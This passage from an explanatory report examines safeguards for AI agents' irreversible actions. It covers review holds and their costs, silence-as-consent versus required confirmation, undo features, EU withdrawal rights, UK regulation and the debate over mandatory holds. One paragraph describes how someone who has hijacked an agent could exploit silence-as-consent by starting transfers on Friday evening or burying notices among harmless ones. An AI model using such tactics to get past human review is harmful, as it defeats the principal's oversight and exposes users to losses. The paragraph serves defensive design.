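|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible only | 60% | 3.3 hours | about +$200 |
| Irreversible only | 13.6% | 3.3 hours | about −$30 |
| Irreversible only, urgent work | 60% | 3.3 hours | about −$300 |
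| All | 60% | 333 hours | about −$9,400 |

The 13.6 percent is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. With two-minute reviews, reviewers have to stop about 20 percent of mistakes for the holds to break even. But people who approve almost everything rarely spend two minutes on a review. An eight-second review, the average in Yan's study, costs about 7 cents and saves an average of 68 cents if reviewers stop 13.6 percent of mistakes. A quick review can be worth its cost even though it misses 86 of every 100 mistakes. It becomes dangerous if a company treats it as real protection and so gives the agent more access.

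If each lost action costs $50, the holds stop being worthwhile once the delay makes more than about 4 percent of wanted actions fail. For urgent purchases, such as a seat on a nearly full flight, it makes more sense for the user to set a price limit in advance than to rely on a hold.

The size of the possible loss matters even more. If a mistaken deletion would destroy a database worth $100,000, a reviewer who stops only 13.6 percent of mistakes still prevents an average of $68 in losses per review. Most irreversible actions put far less at risk. A routine email cannot be unsent, for example, but few emails justify two minutes of a reviewer's time.

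A program could narrow the list further by picking out suspicious actions. If it raised alerts as rarely as British banks do, it would flag 4 to 20 of the 10,000 actions, which a person could review in 8 to 40 minutes. This would help only if the program rarely missed a serious mistake.

### Silence as consent or required confirmation

The ending rule matters more for agents than for people because mistakes are likely to make up a much smaller share of an agent's held actions. Over ten days, the agent in the example would have 1,000 actions held, 5 of them mistakes. Suppose the principal overlooks one notice in five and judges the rest correctly. If silence counts as consent, 1 mistake goes through and all 995 wanted actions go ahead. If the principal has to confirm, no mistakes go through, but 199 wanted actions lapse.

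Confirmation is then the better rule only if a mistake does more than 199 times as much harm as losing a wanted action. When a mistake costs $1,000 and a lost action $50, the ratio is 20, so silence should count as consent. For the $100,000 database the ratio is 2,000, so the agent should wait for an answer before deleting it. The threshold was nine in the earlier example with people, where one request in ten was a mistake.

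An agent can easily ask again the next morning, so a lapsed action often does little harm, whereas a patient who misses an operation has to rearrange it. This makes confirmation less of a burden than the example suggests. But in *Right to History*, an unanswered request counts as rejected, and a rejection still uses up a fifth of the computing budget reserved for the action, to cover checking and recording it.

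Treating silence as consent also gives attackers a weakness to exploit. Someone who has hijacked an agent could start a transfer on Friday evening, or bury its notice among hundreds of harmless ones. Counting only working hours would help against the first tactic, and limiting the number of pending actions would help against the second. The British payment rule does not rely on the customer's silence. The bank itself must pay or refuse by the fourth business day, which it can do because it employs people to decide.

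### Withdrawal rights when an agent buys

The EU's 14-day withdrawal right probably covers most goods that an agent buys online for a consumer, because the consumer is still the buyer and the directive has no exception for orders placed by software. Busch treats the task as adapting the existing rules to agents rather than replacing them, though he does not say outright that the right applies.

An agent's purchase may not bind the consumer in the first place. Online shops must make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, usually by pressing a labeled button. Otherwise, the consumer is not bound. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or the person has to confirm separately. The same doubt applies to films and games, where the consumer loses the withdrawal right by agreeing to an immediate start.

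The right to withdraw suits agent purchases well where it applies. The consumer needs no reason to withdraw, so it does not matter whether the mistake was in the consumer's order or in the agent's reading of it. For goods, the period starts when the parcel arrives, which the consumer is likely to notice, but for services the 14 days could pass before the consumer notices that the agent has signed up for something.

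The cooling-off right is weakest for travel, one of the most common examples of what agents might do. Its exceptions include flights, other passenger transport and hotel bookings. For these, the main protection is a check before the purchase. Busch suggests that the law could require an agent to get renewed confirmation from a person for purchases above a certain price or for certain types of product.

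He also points out that an agent which deals directly with a shop's software never encounters the withdrawal button that EU law now requires. He raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API", a standard way for one program to send a cancellation to another. This could greatly increase withdrawals, because much of the low use of withdrawal rights may come from procrastination, and an agent told to return anything its owner dislikes would not delay. More dissatisfied buyers would get their money back, but shops would handle more returns and probably raise their prices. The law firm Pinsent Masons sees a risk that shoppers will blame the agent to reverse purchases they regret.

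As of July 2026, CERRE expected the European Commission to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the third quarter of the year. Busch wants the act to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, how an agent can acknowledge a duty to pay, and how to protect agents from manipulation. He thinks detailed technical rules should wait until it is clearer which standards agents will use. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any proposal.

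British regulators have so far relied on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance that consumer law applies to a business's AI agents just as it does to its staff, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The guidance is mainly about agents that businesses use, and the law is less certain for shoppers who use their own. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* says it is not yet known whether card protections apply to purchases made inside an AI platform. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* says lawyers have not settled whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since it is not a legal person.

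### The dispute over mandatory holds

*Parallax* comes closest to supporting a hold on every irreversible action. It requires human approval for external actions, on the grounds that no later defense can help once an action has happened, but it sets no minimum wait. One objection is that reviewers would spend most of their time on routine messages and stop paying attention. Letting users approve a whole class of messages in advance could address this, but it would turn the rule into a tiered system.

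The approach with the most support is to sort actions into tiers, with stricter checks for those that are more harmful or harder to repair. By default, the system designed by Waghmare and Sufi asks the user about actions that are irreversible, hard to recover from or merely compensable. It includes compensable actions because compensation may come only after serious harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand, and lists cancellation windows among the tools. The 2026 Singapore Consensus likewise leaves each organization to set its own thresholds for intervening, in proportion to the severity of the problem. However, someone has to assign the tiers, and Sufi's review of the tool register showed how uncertain such ratings are. Rating a doubtful action too low is the more serious mistake, because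 it can lead to the loss of a database rather than some unnecessary reviews.

An undo feature avoids both the delay and the reviewer fatigue that come with holding periods. The snapshots in *Parallax* are modeled on databases, which keep a log so they can reverse faulty changes. Undo is usually better than a hold for files and settings, provided the agent cannot also delete the saved copy. It cannot take back a leaked document or a payment to a stranger, so a hold suits those actions better. A service can also combine the two by hiding a deleted item at once and destroying it a month later.

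Skeptics doubt that companies will keep any safeguard that makes their product slower than a rival's. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks predicts more generally that competition will push companies to give AI systems more autonomy and less supervision. Coding agents partly fit this prediction. Many users turned off permission prompts, and Anthropic then replaced most of the prompts with an automated check. But the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so removing a delay does not always make a product less safe.

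The best evidence against the skeptics comes from British banks. Before the law changed, most of the banks that gave UK Finance data would not hold a suspicious payment past the next business day, because they feared breaking the rules on payment speed. They asked the government for permission to wait longer. Once banks had to reimburse fraud victims, those that had previously reimbursed few had the most to gain from better checks. Six of 12 such firms reported introducing or changing payment delays, according to Frontier Economics, compared with 2 of the 11 that had already reimbursed most victims. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that companies will slow down risky transactions when they pay for the mistakes.

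Nobody has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Applying this rule would require a reliable record of what the customer asked for, but a bank may see only what the agent spent.
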